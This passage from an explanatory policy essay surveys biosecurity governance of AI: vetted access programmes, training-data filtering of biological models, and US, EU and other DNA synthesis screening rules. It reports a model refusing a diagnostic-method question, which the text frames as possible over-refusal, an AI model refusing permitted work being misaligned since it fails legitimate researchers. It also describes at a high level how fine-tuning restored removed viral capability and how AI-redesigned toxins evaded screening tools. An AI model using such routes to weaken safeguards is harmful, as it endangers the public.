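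bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes what can happen next. The author and a colleague asked six models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The four open-weight models all answered, and the colleague, an expert in the subject, gave the best two 85%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's slightly older Opus 5. This was a single question with a single judge, so it says little about the models in general. Still, a biologist who gets a refusal can easily switch to an open model, and so can someone with worse intentions.

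By December 2023 Sandbrink gave these objections more weight. He wrote that open release generally makes further progress easiest and can sometimes help people understand the risks. He asked developers and policymakers to gather evidence on when the risks outweigh the benefits.

That is a fair response to uncertainty, but it leaves open what a developer should do while the evidence comes in. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, whereas published weights can't be recalled, but withholding them hinders legitimate researchers in the meantime. The case for waiting therefore seems strongest for the few tools that pose a specific and serious danger, and weak for the hundreds of others.

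### Vetted access to LLMs

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* closely resembles the scheme Sandbrink outlined for AI lab assistants. It gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work.

OpenAI runs a separate scheme for its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and describe a research purpose that fits their mission. The terms also call for a named person to watch for insider threats, and require the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These measures partly address the risk that a scientist who passes every identity check will misuse the models. Sandbrink had imagined proof of review for particular sensitive requests,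 but OpenAI approves an organisation and its planned uses, so one approval may cover many people and experiments.

OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, is available only to approved users. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States, and in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says university laboratories can apply for cheaper access only if they are in the United States. A university laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka can't get this cheaper access, however careful its work, which is the kind of inequality Sandbrink had warned about.

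Anthropic has made smaller exceptions. When it offered grants for rare disease research in 2026, it told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for an exemption.

SecureBio makes a similar distinction in its tests of how often models refuse biology questions. It sorts the prompts into a narrow group on the most dangerous topics, which it thinks models should refuse, a less dangerous group that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. A company that can't verify researchers has to treat everyone the same on the middle group, so it will either refuse legitimate researchers or answer people who shouldn't get those answers.

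These programmes match Sandbrink's technical requirements fairly well, but they are voluntary. Each company writes its own rules, judges the applications and can change the terms. Each programme also covers only that company's models and does nothing about open models. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had acted voluntarily in blocking the five cases and that no legal guardrails exist.

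### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

Some BDT developers have tried to make open release safer by excluding certain data from training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the genome model Evo 2 with open weights in 2025. Its training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an interface and publishes a smaller version openly. For the open version, it removed viral sequences and sequences connected with a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins from the training data.

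Sandbrink had suggested removing some dual-use papers from the training data of LLMs, but he didn't propose anything similar for BDTs. Filtering training data suits BDTs well because users don't have to prove who they are, and a small academic group can do it without running an interface. However, it also makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Leaving viral data out of a model's training offers limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. In 2025, a group including Oliver Crook, the Oxford researcher who had urged caution in 2023, found that further training on viral data gave Evo 2 some of the capability it had lacked, though the retrained model still performed only modestly. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder, but a truly dangerous tool would still need access controls.

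Some people have therefore considered controlling the data. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent, so keeping the weights private achieves little if the data are public. But a developer who trains on unpublished data can control the tool by controlling the data. Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck, particularly for tools that deal with pathogens, and suggest a higher risk rating for models trained on new experimental results.

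Researchers writing in *Science* in early 2026 proposed several levels of control for biological data, with most data staying open and the strictest rules applying to new data that would make AI models more dangerous. Controls on new data look more promising than controls on old data because many pathogen genomes are already public. GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, offers some precedent, since it requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. But data controls, like controls on tools, can slow vaccine research, and a laboratory in another country may publish similar results.

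### What governments have done about BDTs

Governments have mostly studied BDTs rather than regulated them, partly because testing a BDT can itself be dangerous. Chatbot tests usually check whether the chatbot will reveal something that experts already know. Halstead notes that a test of a BDT might produce a design for a new pathogen, and that checking whether the design works could mean making it. He recommends that governments instead regularly review published papers for signs of dangerous capabilities and keep the results private. This is much safer, but governments can only assess a tool this way after someone has published work on it, and by then the weights may be public too.

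Britain's AI Security Institute was supporting work on biological tools when Halstead wrote, though it concentrated on general-purpose models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, sets out options ranging from letting only researchers with relevant expertise use the riskiest tools to combining literature reviews with voluntary guidelines. In August 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an analysis of 480 biological AI models. Its *Biological AI models* (2026) presents the analysis as a source of policy considerations for the EU, which are not yet rules.

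RAND is building a continuously updated version of its index, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. This work would give BDTs the kind of outside assessment that Sandbrink wanted for LLMs. But RAND can't make a developer act on a bad rating, and it says the calculator won't work as a safety certificate.

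As of December 2026, no government appears to require developers of BDTs to control who uses them. The 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, called for reports but not limits on users. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and a list of high-risk uses, and Halstead found that most BDTs fall under neither. Export controls can apply to some biological data. But under AI law, a developer can still publish the weights of a tool that RAND would rate Red without asking who downloads them.

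## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Sandbrink wanted governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen every order, because making a harmful biological agent usually involves ordering DNA, whichever AI tool someone used to plan or design it.

The idea of screening DNA orders was much older than Sandbrink's paper. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace it to 2006, when a US government advisory board recommended concentrating on the step where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. That year a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a journalist without vetting the order properly. In June 2023 Sandbrink also wanted checks on "other relevant synthetic biology services", but policies since then have dealt mainly with DNA, RNA and the machines that make them.

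### How a supplier checks an order

An order arrives as a string of letters, one for each chemical unit, or nucleotide. Software checks the string one stretch at a time for sequences of concern, which contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin. According to a 2025 guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, each stretch was 200 nucleotides long under the US rules of the time. If the software finds a match, someone has to work out whether it matters. Often it doesn't, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones. Those rules let suppliers exempt a match that posed no known risk.

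The supplier also tries to verify that the customer and their institution are real and have a plausible reason for wanting the sequence. If it still has doubts, it can ask for an explanation or contact a biosafety officer at the institution. It then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. It keeps a record of the order so that investigators can trace the DNA back to whoever ordered it.

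Fifty nucleotides is a short stretch to check. It encodes about 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a typical protein has hundreds. Checking at that length picks up smaller pieces of a dangerous gene than checking longer stretches would, but it also tends to raise more false alarms. Each false alarm takes staff time and delays a customer who has probably done nothing wrong.

Sandbrink called for a legal minimum for screening that binds every supplier, and for software that assesses what a sequence does. Either could be adopted without the other. A law might require every company to run software that misses AI-designed proteins, and even excellent software can't catch dangerous orders at a company that doesn't use it.

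### American policy up to 2025

American screening was voluntary for two decades. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps that began after researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Some suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, partly to stop customers refused by one member from ordering from another. The government issued guidance in 2010. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

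President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also created the reporting rules for large AI models, moved beyond voluntary guidance and led to a framework that the White House published on 29 April 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies*, agencies that fund life sciences research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The government relied on grant conditions because no law let it require suppliers to screen. Suppliers could still refuse, but they would lose their federally funded customers.

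*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, consider whether separate short sequences belonged together, and look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from no listed organism. The last requirement partly met Sandbrink's technical demand because it was based on what a sequence does, but it covered only sequences whose effects were already known.

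President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left the framework's status uncertain. On 5 May 2025 he signed another order, giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and asking them to extend screening to research without federal funding. The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page on the subject, said that agencies would revise or replace the rules it described. A university buying DNA in 2026 might not have known which requirements would last.

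### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It was 15 months late and came three weeks after the second stage of the old framework was due to begin. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages, and fully in October 2027.

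The biggest change concerns who checks that screening works. Under the old framework suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening software and the suppliers. The comparison below draws mainly on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

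| Subject | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence that suppliers must check | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice, following NIST standards where they existed | Only software that NIST has verified |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |
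| Benchtop synthesizers | Conditions on their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that owns a benchtop synthesizer no longer sends orders to a company that could check them, so the rule on synthesizers requires new machines to run the check themselves.

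A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to supervise purchases. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers the views that three specialists gave *Science*. One, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in a short time. Another, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whose group had recommended universal screening in 2023, welcomed the policy and thought it would make misuse harder. He also found some of its key wording vague, questioned whether the minimum length was strict enough, and expected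 a heavy burden on institutions' biosafety staff.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised the more basic objection that synthesis from scratch is only one way to obtain or alter genetic material, and a policy aimed at synthetic DNA does not cover the others. She also pointed out that the rule on machines applies only to new ones, and that manufacturers are merely encouraged to take back the many already in laboratories. She considers screening necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

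Gronvall's objection shows that screening has limits, but it isn't much of an argument against having it. Mehta and Hopkins cite work by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, which examined more than 200 other physical chokepoints and still concluded that DNA synthesis was the one to concentrate on. Sentinel Bio already backed screening, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, screening would make little difference only if Gronvall's other routes were as easy as ordering DNA online, which seems unlikely for most of the people Sandbrink had in mind.

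A bigger problem is that the policy binds only people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25% of American human pathogen research has no federal funding. That figure may understate the gap, because it describes research in general, and someone planning an attack may well have no federal grant to lose.

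Many suppliers sell to both kinds of customer and may find it simplest to screen everybody. The policy encourages this but doesn't require it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

### Bills that would cover private buyers

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would back this up with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. This is very close to the mandatory baseline Sandbrink asked for in both versions of his paper. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a bipartisan House bill, introduced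 on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce these bills unless they pass in the next few weeks. NTI's preferred law would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules and require it to review them every two years. It would also cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and apply to both domestic and foreign sales.

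The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. Other signatories include Endy, Esvelt, former national security officials, and executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Jonas Sandbrink signed as co-founder and chief executive of BioTrust. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and the full list of names.

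AI executives have a reason to like this proposal, since it gives the work to another industry. DNA companies that already screen orders have a commercial motive too, because a law would impose the same expense on rivals that now save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench big suppliers, which find compliance easier. They propose that NIST publish clear standards and that more firms sell screening as a service, so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems.

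Self-interest doesn't explain all the signatures, though. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a book sceptical of many claims about AI, signed the letter, as did the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group known for publishing open models. The signatories concede that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed" and argue that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI".

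The signatories emphasize record-keeping more than Sandbrink did in 2023. They want suppliers to keep customers' orders and sequence data so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed, including one made up of sequences that would not have raised concern individually. They also expect that knowing orders are traceable will deter some people. It would probably deter a scientist with a career to protect, but it seems unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

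### Suppliers in other countries

DNA is easy to ship, so foreign suppliers matter even when a country has its own screening rule. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think the reason many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen is that their governments haven't yet taken up the subject, not that anyone there opposes it.

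Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins still describe it as voluntary in October 2026, with nothing like the American threat to withdraw funding. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go much further, making screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. If the Act is adopted as proposed, it will meet Sandbrink's demand for a legal requirement more fully than anything now in force in the United States, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect that before 2027. A New Zealand bill that would also bind private companies has stalled over an unrelated argument about genetically modified organisms.

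China has no national screening rule, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins hope that trade can partly replace diplomacy in getting foreign suppliers to screen. American buyers account for perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want their business would have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that those rules could plausibly affect about half of all orders. Their estimate depends on rules for the whole American market, which Congress hasn't passed, and on foreign suppliers screening all their customers, not only the American ones.

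A realistic target may be lower than Sandbrink's. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include having more than 80% of suppliers check both orders and customers. That would be a great improvement, but the remaining suppliers could still undo much of it if customers knew which ones they were. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily identify those suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with public certification, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers they are allowed to use.

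### Recognising sequences that nobody has seen before

Sandbrink's technical demand follows from the fact that a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. Human myoglobin and haemoglobin, for instance, both carry oxygen and fold in much the same way, but their chains match at only about a quarter of their positions. Software that compares sequences can therefore overlook a protein that does the same job as a known toxin. Protein design tools can produce such proteins on request, much faster than evolution does.

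According to NTI, screening can give an inconclusive result when a sequence is unlike anything in nature. The supplier must then either investigate, which is slow and expensive, or fill the order without knowing what the sequence is. As more laboratories use AI to design useful proteins, more harmless orders will contain such sequences.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign known proteins of concern and ran the sequences through four screening tools, which did not detect them reliably. After the team worked with the developers on upgrades, the screening tools detected, on average, about 97% of the redesigned proteins that looked most likely to still work.

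This is encouraging, mainly because the repair was quick and the companies cooperated. But the researchers used software to predict which proteins would work and did not make them, so the study can't show how many of the missed 3% would have been harmful. It also tested only new versions of known dangerous proteins. Sandbrink had called these "functional equivalents" and said that screening would eventually have to cover "completely novel hazardous agents" as well. Screening software would have no known protein to compare those agents with, so it would have to predict harm from the sequence alone. Nobody has shown that it can do this reliably without flagging many harmless orders.

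Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on a fixed list of sequences may quickly become obsolete, and prefer standards that measure what a screening tool can detect. NIST has been developing such tests for several years. Under the November policy, it will control both the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it, so it could start using predicted function as a criterion without a new policy. It is unclear whether it will, and its duties under the policy depend on funding. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening tools specifically on AI-designed sequences.

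Watermarks might also help suppliers when a screening result is inconclusive. A watermark is a pattern that a design tool leaves in its output and other software can detect later. SynthID Bio, for example, is meant for AI-designed proteins. A supplier could use the watermark to learn which tool a sequence came from, and the tool's developer might be able to identify who made it. The watermark wouldn't show whether the protein was dangerous, and its absence would prove very little, because developers choose whether to add one. Few biological AI tools have any safeguards, so for now most AI-designed sequences will probably arrive unmarked.
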